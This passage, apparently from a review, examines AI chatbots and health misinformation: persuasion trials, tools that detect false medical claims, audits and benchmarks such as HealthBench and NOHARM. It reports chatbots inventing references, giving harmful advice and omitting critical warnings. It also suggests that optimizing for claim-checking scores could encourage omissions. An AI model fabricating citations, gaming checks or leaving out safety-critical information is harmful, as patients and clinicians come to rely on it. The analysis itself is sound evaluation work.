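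Researchers have better evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs, because they can test this ethically. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the best-known experiment in 2024. More than 2,000 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against it with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Some of the theories concerned COVID-19, but most were not medical.

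Nan cites trials in which conversations with chatbots improved vaccine confidence and the intention to get vaccinated more than static information did. But in a 2025 trial with parents hesitant to vaccinate their children against human papillomavirus, Neil Sehgal and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot raised intention to vaccinate in the short term no more than standard public health material did. A health agency with a good leaflet might therefore gain little from a chatbot, unless parents who would ignore a leaflet are willing to talk to one. Parents who say they intend to vaccinate also may not do so.

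These trials make it harder to argue that AI persuasion never works, which also matters for disinformation. If a chatbot can talk people out of a false belief in a few minutes, a chatbot with the opposite instructions might talk them into one. The two effects may not be equally strong, because a model arguing for the truth can cite real evidence, and its claims hold up when people check them.

The trials also did not test whether corrections would reach people outside a study, because the researchers recruited the participants and gave them a chatbot to talk to. Outside a trial, someone who believes that vaccines cause autism has little reason to seek out a chatbot that will contradict them.

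*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, compares three other remedies that work at different moments. Debunking can reduce a false belief after someone has seen the claim, but it does not protect them from the next one. Prebunking teaches people in advance to recognize manipulative techniques, such as promoting a miracle cure that doctors are supposedly hiding, but it does not show them whether a particular new claim is true. Prompts to think about accuracy before sharing may slow a claim's spread, though the effect depends on the audience. None of the three would help much against a convincing fake video of a real doctor calmly recommending the wrong pill, because the viewer sees nothing suspicious.

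### Why surveys of AI users cannot settle the question

A survey could find that people who often use AI believe more vaccine myths than other people even if AI had no effect on their beliefs. Suppose it covers 1,000 younger and 1,000 older adults. Among the younger adults, 60% use AI often and 30% believe a certain myth. Among the older adults, 20% use AI often and 10% believe it. Within each age group, frequent users are no more likely than others to believe the myth. Across the whole survey, 25% of frequent users would believe it, compared with about 17% of everyone else, because more of the frequent users are young.

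| | Frequent AI users | Believers among them | Other people | Believers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 600 | 180 | 400 | 120 |
| Older | 200 | 20 | 800 | 80 |
| Total | 800 | 200 (25%) | 1,200 | 200 (17%) |

Frequent users are 50% more likely to believe the myth, purely because more of them are young. An analyst can remove this distortion by comparing people of the same age, but such comparisons are possible only for characteristics that the survey recorded. Distrust of doctors is harder to measure, and it could lead people both to believe the myth and to ask a chatbot instead of a doctor. In that case, the belief or the distrust behind it came before the chatbot use.

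AI might even have reduced the number of believers. If frequent users had been far more likely to believe the myth before they used chatbots, the survey would still show more believers among them even after chatbots had talked some of them out of it. Surveying the same people before and after they start using AI would show whether the belief or the AI use came first. A stronger test would be to randomly encourage some people to take their vaccine questions to a chatbot for several months, then compare the beliefs of the two groups, including people who ignored the encouragement.

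## How false medical text is detected

Doctors cannot read billions of chatbot messages a week, so researchers are building software to find the false claims in them. This software may check whether a machine wrote the text, whether the text is true, or whether the model that generated it had high uncertainty.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. In the experiment by Spitale and colleagues, GPT-3 wrote many accurate tweets. Pediatricians wrote the old, incorrect advice to withhold peanuts. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that names the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, as KRAS G12C on some attempts, which is correct, and as KRAS G12D on others. That model is uncertain even when its answer is correct. Another model may have learned a popular myth and repeat it every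 time, with no sign of uncertainty.

### Whether a machine wrote it

Many authorship detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model (its perplexity) and treat very predictable text as a sign of machine writing. But people who write plainly or follow a template also produce predictable text. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on English exam essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors attributed more than half of the essays to a machine. OpenAI withdrew its own detector that July because it was inaccurate. It had recognized 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Newer detectors may do better, but hospital notes are hard to classify because they are full of stock phrases.

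A developer can instead watermark text by making the model favor certain tokens in a secret pattern that matching software recognizes. Watermarking causes fewer false alarms, but rewriting the text weakens the pattern. A seller of sham cures can also use a free model without a watermark.

Authorship matters most when a medical text relies on its author's experience or expertise. If a machine wrote a drug testimonial attributed to a patient, or a drug warning attributed to a cardiologist, the reader has been deceived even if what it says about the drug is true. For most other medical text, the reader needs to know whether it is true.

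### Checking one claim at a time

Software can check whether a text is true by splitting it into single claims, retrieving evidence for each, judging whether the evidence supports the claim, and combining the verdicts. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) does this for hospital text, using the patient's own record as the evidence. Llama 3.1 70B, a free model from 2024, splits both the text and the record into short statements. For each claim, a search finds up to 50 relevant statements from the record. The model then labels the claim "supported," "not supported" or "not addressed" and gives a reason.

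In one example, the system checked 30 claims in a model's summary of a 77-year-old man's hospital stay for a bile duct infection and found support for 27. The summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason doctors had intubated him, but according to the nursing notes, they had done it for a procedure. The summary also mentioned vomiting, which did not appear in the retrieved notes.

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements about 100 patients. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling the statements, with three clinicians assigned to each. On summaries written by a model, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus for 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. Clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of the claims and 84.7% of the sentences. Chung and colleagues suggest from these results that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician.

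That comparison favors the software, because a consensus contains fewer mistakes than one person's labels. Suppose that each clinician independently picks the right one of two labels 94% of the time. Two of them will then agree in only about 89% of cases:

$0.94^2+0.06^2\approx 0.89$

By this reasoning, a typical clinician would match the consensus on about 94% of single claims, which is better than VeriFact, and on about 92% of sentences, which is similar to VeriFact.

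The clinicians also disagreed most about statements that might be unsupported. Where at least one of the three chose "not supported," agreement was only 31% to 34%. A two-to-one split produces one agreeing pair out of three, or 33%, so the clinicians can seldom have been unanimous that a statement lacked support. Such labels are therefore an unreliable standard for testing how well a detector finds unsupported statements.

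VeriFact did worse on summaries doctors wrote, matching the consensus on about 79% of statements even when "not supported" and "not addressed" counted as the same verdict. The doctors knew things that were not in the available notes. The same problem would arise if a doctor corrected a model's draft with something the patient had just said. The record can also be wrong. If staff have copied a misdiagnosis from note to note, the system will find support for it.

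### A sore knee

Suppose a 70-year-old man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks his clinic's chatbot about his sore knee. It replies: "Ibuprofen relieves pain from knee arthritis. Take 400 milligrams up to three times a day. If the pain lasts more than ten days, see your doctor."

The software first splits the reply into three claims. An instruction such as "take 400 milligrams" is neither true nor false, so the software has to turn it into a statement about whether the dose is suitable. It must also keep the "if" in the last sentence, because dropping it would leave a different claim, "the patient should see a doctor". It then looks for evidence in the medical literature, the patient's record or both.

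| Claim | Verdict from the literature | Verdict with the patient's record added |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen relieves pain from knee arthritis | Supported | Supported |
| 400 milligrams up to three times a day is a suitable dose | Supported for adults in general | Not supported: with warfarin, ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding |
| If the pain lasts more than ten days, the patient should see a doctor | Supported | Supported |

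The reply scores 100% against the literature and 67% once the software adds the record. Neither score reflects the danger, because both are averages that give the dose the same weight as the advice about when to see a doctor. A clinic would do better to look at the worst verdict.

The search could easily miss the problem because the man's record mentions warfarin but not ibuprofen. Looking for statements that resemble the claim might return only notes about his knee. The software also has to retrieve his medication list, and the judging model has to recognize that the two drugs interact. In the VeriFact tests, the number of statements retrieved affected accuracy more than any other setting.

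### Why the same answers can score 32% or 95%

Splitting text into separate claims also causes errors. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) describe a sentence that advises a patient to see a specialist if certain tests are rare. FActScore, a method designed for biographies, extracted the claim "The tests are rare," which the sentence does not assert. VeriFact made a similar mistake with a list of tests and their combined findings, producing the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had ruled out an infection around the eye.

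MedScore splits answers into claims, keeping such conditions and rewriting instructions as statements. In a very small sample of three answers, annotators judged 72% of MedScore's claims valid and 19% of FActScore's. Huang and colleagues then scored 300 answers that a model had produced by expanding doctors' replies on Reddit. They used three splitting methods and four ways of judging the claims, two of which relied only on what a model had learned in training.

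| Splitting method | GPT-4o's knowledge | OpenBioLLM's knowledge | The doctor's reply | Retrieved medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 32% | 84% | 81% | 45% |
| MedScore | 70% | 95% | 93% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 82% | 94% | 94% | 65% |

The answers are nearly the same throughout the table, but the share of claims judged "true" ranges from 32% to 95%. Most of the answers' content came from doctors, so the 63% in the MedScore row probably reflects the search more than the accuracy of the answers. Huang and colleagues found that true claims failed mainly because the search returned no relevant passage. Vague claims pass easily because they match many documents. VeriScore's scores are also high partly because it checked fewer claims. It extracted about four per answer, compared with MedScore's 14, and none in 44 of the 300 answers.

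### Whether a citation supports its sentence

Software checks a citation by following the same steps, except that it fetches the cited document instead of searching for evidence. The *Lancet* audit of fabricated references checked only whether each cited paper existed. A real paper may not support the sentence that cites it, for example if the sentence is about knee pain and the paper reports a trial on back pain.

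Kevin Wu and colleagues automated this check for medical answers. They reported in 2025 that about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, lacked support from the sources it cited, even though it could search the web. Seeing a genuine link after each sentence would not have alerted a reader to this.

A citation check passes a false statement if the cited source is also false, as when a description of bixonimania cites one of the hoax preprints. It also rejects a true statement if the model cites the wrong paper for it. The check is therefore most useful when someone has already decided which sources to trust.

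### Asking the same question ten times

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. It needs no library of evidence. The software puts the same question to the model several times, usually ten, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. Another model then compares the answers and groups two together if each implies the other, so "It targets KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12C is the target" count as one meaning. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the entropy is

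$H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$

Suppose that six of ten answers name KRAS G12C, three name G12D and one names a different gene. Then

$H=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90$

Ten answers with different meanings would give a semantic entropy of 2.30, the maximum, and ten answers with the same meaning would give 0. The original method weights each answer by its probability, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counts work about as well. For a long answer, the software splits the text into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and asks the model those questions.

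Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, some of them biomedical, compared with 0.69 for a method that measured only variation in wording. Those models date from 2023, but the method is still in use. *Calibrated?* (2026) cites two other studies in calling it the most consistently calibrated measure of uncertainty for clinical questions.

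If all ten answers name G12D, the entropy is 0 and the error goes undetected. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not catch errors that a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently. In medicine, common diseases make this problem worse. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model that keeps answering "flu" because flu is common in its training text, so its consistency is weak evidence that the patient has flu.

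Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the problem on trivia and science questions. They drew 15 extra answers to each question and separated the errors that the model repeated every time from those that varied. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low scores are almost guaranteed by definition, since identical answers have no entropy. More worryingly, repeated errors were about as frequent or slightly more frequent in larger models, even though varying errors were far rarer. If this pattern holds for current models, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

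Common misconceptions are hard to detect for the same reason. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 on a test of questions that people often get wrong.

A second model can help detect errors, because different models tend to repeat different ones. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same one in only 9.6% of cases. The benefit is probably smaller for popular health myths, which both models may have learned from the same web pages.

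Another option is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) combined a probe with entropy in four small models, aiming for a system that declines to answer whenever the risk of error is too high. With Ministral 8B and biomedical questions, a system using entropy alone had to decline nearly all the questions to bring its error rate on the rest down to 15%. Adding the probe helped there and in most other tests, but not reliably on the hardest medical questions. A probe also requires labeled examples and access to the model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots do not have.

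### Probabilities from a single answer

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one, so some researchers instead use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own tokens. This worked well on medical licensing exam questions in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, with an AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-4o. Those questions had fixed options, so a single token could give the whole answer.

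A model's uncertainty is harder to measure in free text. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity," a term it wrote as five tokens. The model was very uncertain about the first token, "Ant," but once it had written that, the rest of the term followed with high probability. Averaging the uncertainty over all five tokens would hide most of it.

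*Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* used a separate model to score how predictable each diagnosis was in lists of possible diagnoses for 392 published cases. The correct diagnosis was more predictable than the average wrong one in about 90% of the lists, but it was the most predictable diagnosis in only about a quarter of them. A doctor who picked the most predictable diagnosis would therefore usually pick a wrong one.

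In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and Islam (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions and found that some models still chose a wrong option with high confidence instead of declining to answer.

### Why most alarms can be false

Like the knowledge-graph filter, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when false claims are rare. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's claims are false. A detector flags 90% of the false claims (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the true ones (its specificity). Out of 10,000 claims, it correctly flags 180 of the 200 false ones but also flags 980 of the 9,800 true ones. The share of alarms that are right is

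$\dfrac{0.02\times 0.9}{0.02\times 0.9+0.98\times 0.1}\approx 15.5\%$

If 30% of the claims were false, 79% of the same detector's alarms would be right. A detector that works well on social media may therefore raise many false alarms in a clinic. Its alarms also become less reliable as chatbots make fewer false claims, even if the detector does not change.

The detector can still save work, because a pharmacist who reviewed the 1,160 flagged claims would find 180 of the 200 errors without reading the other 8,840. But a program that deleted every flagged claim would remove more than five true claims for each false one. The detector would need a specificity of about 98% for even half of its alarms to be correct at this error rate.

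### Pregnancy advice on TikTok

False claims are much more common in health videos. In *RELIANCE*, Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026) collected the top six TikTok videos in January 2025 for each of 56 questions about pregnancy and the time around it. They first tried splitting the transcripts with a language model, but some of the resulting claims were wrong or lacked context, so clinicians picked out the health claims themselves, 409 in all. The clinicians judged 69.9% of the claims and 59.4% of the videos accurate, and a video's popularity was almost unrelated to its accuracy.

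Four models then judged whether each individual claim was accurate and, separately, whether each video contained anything inaccurate. The last row of the table gives the score for calling everything accurate.

| Model | Correct on single claims | Correct on whole videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 84.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | 80.3% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.2% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.2% | 66.9% |
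| No detector, everything called accurate | 69.9% | 59.4% |

Most of the models score only 7 to 10 points above the last row. Balloli and colleagues attribute the lower scores on whole videos to the difficulty of finding a false claim in a long text. There may be another reason, because the last row also falls by about 10 points. A video can contain several claims, so inaccurate videos are more common than inaccurate claims, and a model that tends to answer "accurate" scores lower on videos for that reason alone.

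Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web did not improve its detection of inaccuracies, though this test used only 30 samples. All four models date from 2025 or earlier. The clinicians sometimes disagreed with each other. For example, one thought that hot baths increase the risk of miscarriage, while another considered them safe. Filters designed for other kinds of harm cannot replace checking claims. OpenAI's moderation model, for instance, flagged the question "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence.

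### Languages with little training data

Developers have far less text in Bangla (Bengali) than in English, so detectors might do worse in it. Farid, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages*, translated the transcripts of 286 videos, many about mental health, and tested models small enough to run offline. The best, Phi-4, had a precision of 80.9% and a recall of 52.7%, so most of what it flagged was right, but it missed nearly half of what it should have flagged. Its F1 score was 63.8% over all the claims but only 15.5% when calculated for each video and then averaged. It must have scored close to zero on many videos, perhaps including some that had nothing to flag.

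The effect of language varied by model. Phi-4 did worse on the English originals (an F1 score of 42.4%) than on the Bangla translations, Qwen3-8B scored about 56% in both languages, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 34.0% in English to 23.4% in Bangla. The scores are weak evidence about either health claim extraction or misinformation detection, because the paper sometimes describes them as measuring one and sometimes the other. Translated English videos may also be easier than videos by Bangla speakers, who use idioms and refer to remedies that a translation would not contain.

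In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy and two other detectors on general knowledge and academic questions in five languages. Asked for the capital of Irion County, Texas, Llama 70B answered correctly in English and German but wrongly in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. In the languages with less training data, the models' accuracy fell sharply, often several times as much as the detectors' accuracy. Detectors trained only on English examples did not work well in other languages, but adding examples in the target language helped.

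A detector that catches the same share of errors in every language still misses more errors in languages where the model makes more. If it catches 80% of errors, and the model makes 10 errors per hundred answers in English and 40 in Bengali, the detector misses 2 errors in English and 8 in Bengali.

### What the text leaves out

If the chatbot had told the man on warfarin only that ibuprofen relieves pain from knee arthritis, a claim checker would have given the reply a perfect score, because it checks only the claims a reply contains and would miss the absence of a warning about bleeding. Chung and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both acknowledge that their systems do not measure omissions. Semantic entropy has the same gap, because ten replies that all leave out the warning are consistent with one another. Training a model to score well on such checks might even make omissions more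 common, because each additional claim could lower the score.

Software can check a summary in the opposite direction by looking for the record's facts in the summary, much as clinicians did by hand with GPT-4's consultation notes. Someone must still decide which facts are important, because a good summary leaves out most of the record.

*WHBench* (2026) checks answers to questions about women's health against a list of requirements written by experts. Its results show how uneven omissions can be. Across 22 models, the share of responses that recognized when a problem was urgent ranged from 88.7% to 100%, while the share that dealt properly with contraindications (reasons a patient should not have a treatment) ranged from 18.4% to 94.3%. A similar list for knee pain would catch the missing warning only if its author had thought of blood thinners.

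## How medical errors are counted: audits and benchmarks

The chatbot's reply to the man on warfarin made three claims, and the one about the dose was dangerous. The reply's error rate would be 33% in a study that counts claims and 100% in one that counts whole answers.

An error rate depends not only on the unit of counting but also on who the graders are, what they know, and whether they count omissions. It also depends on the questions, because a model that handles colds well may fail on a rare cancer, and on the date, because companies replace their models every few months. Published error rates for medical answers range from about 3% to about 50%. These differences could produce much of that spread even among equally good models.

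### Prompts designed to strain a chatbot

The highest of these rates comes from an audit that Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025 they gave 50 prompts to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek), with ten prompts each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that two experts per subject graded the 250 answers and rated 49.6% of them problematic (30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic).

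According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm. The experts also considered completeness and whether the chatbot gave unscientific claims the same weight as scientific ones, so an answer could be problematic without containing a false sentence.

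The team designed the prompts to push the chatbots toward misinformation. In *When AI gets health questions wrong*, Jeukendrup, one of the researchers, defends this choice because fear, headlines and prior beliefs shape the questions people really ask. That is a good reason to run such a test, and the patients in MedRedFlag did ask such questions, but the audit did not measure how often people ask them. Suppose ordinary questions produce problematic answers 10% of the time. If one question in ten is as difficult as those in the audit, the overall rate is about 14%. If half are, it is about 30%. Tiller and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may have overstated the problem.

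The form of the prompt also affected the results. Closed prompts had a limited set of acceptable answers, while open-ended ones usually asked for a list. Open-ended prompts produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. If half the prompts were open-ended, 32% of the answers to them were highly problematic, compared with 7% of answers to closed prompts. The same audit could have reported either figure by using only one form of prompt.

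The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. This may reflect the quality of online writing about these subjects, or the nutrition prompts may have been harder. Differences between the chatbots are also uncertain. BMJ Group reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic, but that number probably includes answers rated somewhat problematic. If it didn't, the other four chatbots would have had only 20 highly problematic answers among them, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that overall quality did not differ significantly between chatbots.

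When the team asked the chatbots for scientific references, the median completeness score was 40%. Jeukendrup reports that no chatbot gave a complete and accurate list for any prompt. The chatbots declined to answer only twice in 250 attempts.

Newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, a study from August 2026, reported that the share of invented references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Omitting references can keep the number of invented ones low, but it leaves readers without sources to check.

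All five chatbots have changed since February 2025, so the 49.6% figure does not describe their current answers. A more recent audit, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, examined 44 answers about a wrist injury and found an inaccurate or misleading statement in 8 of them (18.2%). Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave four of these answers each, ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none, and no answer met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. Each chatbot answered only 11 questions, so one that made such errors in 24% of its answers would still have about a 5% chance of making none. The lower rate is also weak evidence of progress, because there is much less misinformation about a wrist injury than about stem cells.

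### HealthBench

An audit needs new experts every time a company releases a model. OpenAI's HealthBench, a benchmark released in May 2025, avoids this by having physicians write down in advance what a good answer contains. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, with about 48,000 criteria for grading replies. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that the tested model replies to the last message in a conversation, and GPT-4.1, another model, checks which of that conversation's criteria the reply meets.

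Each criterion is worth a number of points, and criteria that describe something harmful or unhelpful have negative points. The score for a reply is

$\text{score}=\dfrac{\text{points for all criteria met, including negative ones}}{\text{total positive points available}}$

Suppose a mother asks about a fever in her six-week-old baby. Under the criteria, a reply earns 10 points for telling her to get medical care immediately, 6 for explaining why fever is dangerous at that age and 4 for plain language, and loses 8 for recommending ibuprofen, which is unsuitable for babies so young. A reply that tells her in plain language to go to the hospital but also recommends ibuprofen scores $(10+4-8)/20=30\%$. A reply that explains the danger in plain language but never tells her to seek care scores 50%, though it may well be more dangerous.

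HealthBench counts omissions, which claim checkers miss, but it combines them with faults of style and explanation in one score, so a score of 60% does not mean that 40% of replies are wrong. A patient usually sees only one reply, and an average over 5,000 conversations can hide an occasional bad one. When OpenAI had models answer the same question 16 times, the worst score could be a third lower than the average, according to TechRound, a technology news site.

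OpenAI also released two subsets of HealthBench. HealthBench Consensus keeps only criteria that several physicians endorsed, and HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations that leading models handled badly. In OpenAI's 2025 results, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the full benchmark, about 89% on Consensus and 0.0% on Hard. A company could make the same model look much better or worse by choosing which of the three scores to advertise.

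Scores from different dates are also hard to compare. The reasoning model o3 scored 31.6% on Hard in 2025. LLM Reference's *HealthBench Hard* lists the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol at 31.1% in June 2026, or 33.1% after an adjustment for length, which favors short replies because long ones tend to meet more criteria. Medical answers probably improved over that year, but differences in the instructions, the grading or the time allowed for reasoning could each hide the improvement. OpenAI also misconfigured the HealthBench tests for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, and corrected the scores 19 days later.

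A successor, HealthBench Professional, uses real conversations between clinicians and chatbots. LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first among three models in mid-2026, with a length-adjusted score of 60.5%. That score is not comparable with the model's score on HealthBench Hard, because the conversations and criteria differ.

OpenAI wrote the benchmark, supplied the grader and sells several of the models that score best on it. Other developers can run the test themselves, which limits how far OpenAI could skew the results in its favor. OpenAI's other evidence is harder to check. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs than older models and physicians did in a review of 3,500 responses, but has not published the results for outside review.

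### NOHARM

HealthBench measures how good an answer is. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) aims to measure how often a doctor who followed a model's advice exactly could harm a patient.

The cases come from Stanford Health Care, where a primary care doctor can send a specialist a written question about a patient. The team started with 4,356 such consultations from 2023 and 2024, picked 149 candidates and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then approved 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. They also chose ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history, which produced 1,000 variants.

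Eight language models proposed 17,278 things a doctor might do in these cases, some sensible and some not, and the team merged them into 4,249 distinct actions. Three physicians rated each action independently, for a total of 12,747 ratings on this scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Error if the model |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | Appropriate; leaving it out could cause severe, moderate or mild harm | Omits the action |
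| 6, 5, 4 | Uncertain | No error |
| 3, 2, 1 | Inappropriate; doing it could cause mild, moderate or severe harm | Recommends the action |

An action counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Their ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had turned blue and had unstable blood pressure after an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. She wanted to continue treatment, and her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent a reaction.

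The team's main analysis covered 20 language models and four retrieval tools built for clinicians, most of them tested in May and June 2026. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any system's. Doing nothing can only cause errors of omission, so in the other 63% of cases, leaving something out could not have been a severe error. This makes the worst system's result poorer than it first appears. If four fifths of its severe errors were omissions, it left out something critical in about 20 of every 37 cases where that was possible.

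Doing nothing is also an easy standard to beat, because a doctor who asks a specialist for advice normally gets some. Wu and colleagues argue that the comparison is relevant where patients wait a long time for specialists, but even there the primary care doctor would usually do something in the meantime.

The count of omissions is strict because the grading software often recorded an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Wu and colleagues say their rates describe performance on these cases, not rates of harm in real clinics. The cases were puzzling outpatient problems that a doctor had chosen to refer, so the rates may not apply to simple questions or emergencies.

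The team ranked the systems by an F1 score like the one for the knowledge-graph filter, but weighted mild, moderate and severe errors 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case has one appropriate action at the severe level, two at the moderate level and four at the mild level, for a total weight of 44. A model that names every action except the severe one gets a recall of $20/44$, or 45%, although it named six of the seven. The team chose these weights because they kept the ranking stable, so the weights don't imply that one severe error does as much damage as 24 mild ones.

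Newer evidence from a different task also points to omissions. Artificial Analysis tests models on medical records and grades each response separately for completeness and for accuracy, meaning whether it contradicts the record. The highest accuracy score is 98.9%, from GPT-6.2 Sol, but the highest completeness score is only 64.8%, from Claude Sonnet 5.5. A hospital that looked only at the accuracy scores would miss the omissions.

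### Tools built for clinicians

The four clinical tools, which retrieve medical articles and guidelines, had the lowest rates of severe error in NOHARM and, as a group, outscored the four best general models. Every system did worse on the variants with irrelevant changes, but the clinical tools' scores fell less. Asking for thorough advice raised the general models' scores but lowered the clinical tools' scores, perhaps because those tools' developers had already given them suitable instructions.

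By contrast, researchers at NYU Langone found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. EMARKETER notes that the general models' training data may have included medical exams, and that OpenAI created HealthBench, one of the tests. A product designed to give doctors short, sourced advice may also lose points on criteria written for conversations with patients.

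Access to the products could explain some of the conflict. Wu and colleagues tested only clinical tools whose companies provided a programming interface, and a company that expects to do badly has little reason to provide one. They also tested some products by hand, as a doctor would use them. Every product with both results scored lower by hand than through the interface, although they ran the two tests at different times. Neither study settles whether a hospital should buy a clinical tool, but NOHARM is the better guide for written advice on referred patients because that is what it tested.

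### Physicians with and without AI

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study with 101 US physicians in general specialties. Each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. The order varied between physicians, and the team graded the 606 plans by the same method as the models' answers.

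Plans scored higher when physicians had access to AI, either GPT-5.4 or a tool of their choice. The study assigned the conditions at random, so access to AI is the likely cause. The gains were modest, and physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. Among physicians assigned to use AI, those who used it scored much higher than those who did not. This comparison is less reliable because the physicians who chose to use AI may have differed in skill or had easier cases.

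Physicians who used the chat exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with the model per case, and those who exchanged more did no better. The physicians often left out appropriate recommendations from the model. If they had added everything it recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the model's alone, because each included useful actions that the other missed.

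Physicians may have left out some actions for a reason. For example, some might consider follow-up instructions too obvious to write down, or a nurse's job. The grading method may also favor models over physicians, because language models proposed the actions on the list. A physician who recommended something sensible that none of the eight models had proposed would have received no credit for it. These objections weaken the claim that AI alone outperforms physicians more than they weaken the finding that AI helped, since the team graded plans with and without AI in the same way.

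### Language models as graders

HealthBench and NOHARM both use language models to grade answers, which raises the question of whether the graders are accurate. Simple agreement with physicians is a poor test. If two graders each call 90% of answers safe at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$\kappa=\dfrac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If these two graders agreed on 91% of answers, kappa would be $(0.91-0.82)/(1-0.82)=0.5$, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

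NOHARM's grader agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. On 1,410 judgments, kappa was 0.804 between the grader and physicians and 0.784 among physicians, with partial credit for near misses. The Decoder reports a similar result for HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. In both cases, physicians had already decided what a good answer should contain, so the model only had to recognize whether an answer included it, such as a recommendation for a urine culture.

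Graders without such a list must make the medical judgment themselves. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had Ministral-14B, a small free model, answer 3,000 questions from three collections. Five models, including Ministral itself, then scored each of the 2,849 usable answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, such as false information, loss of privacy and unnecessary expense. The framework labels an answer "critical" if the median of the five scores reaches 0.4 for any kind of harm.

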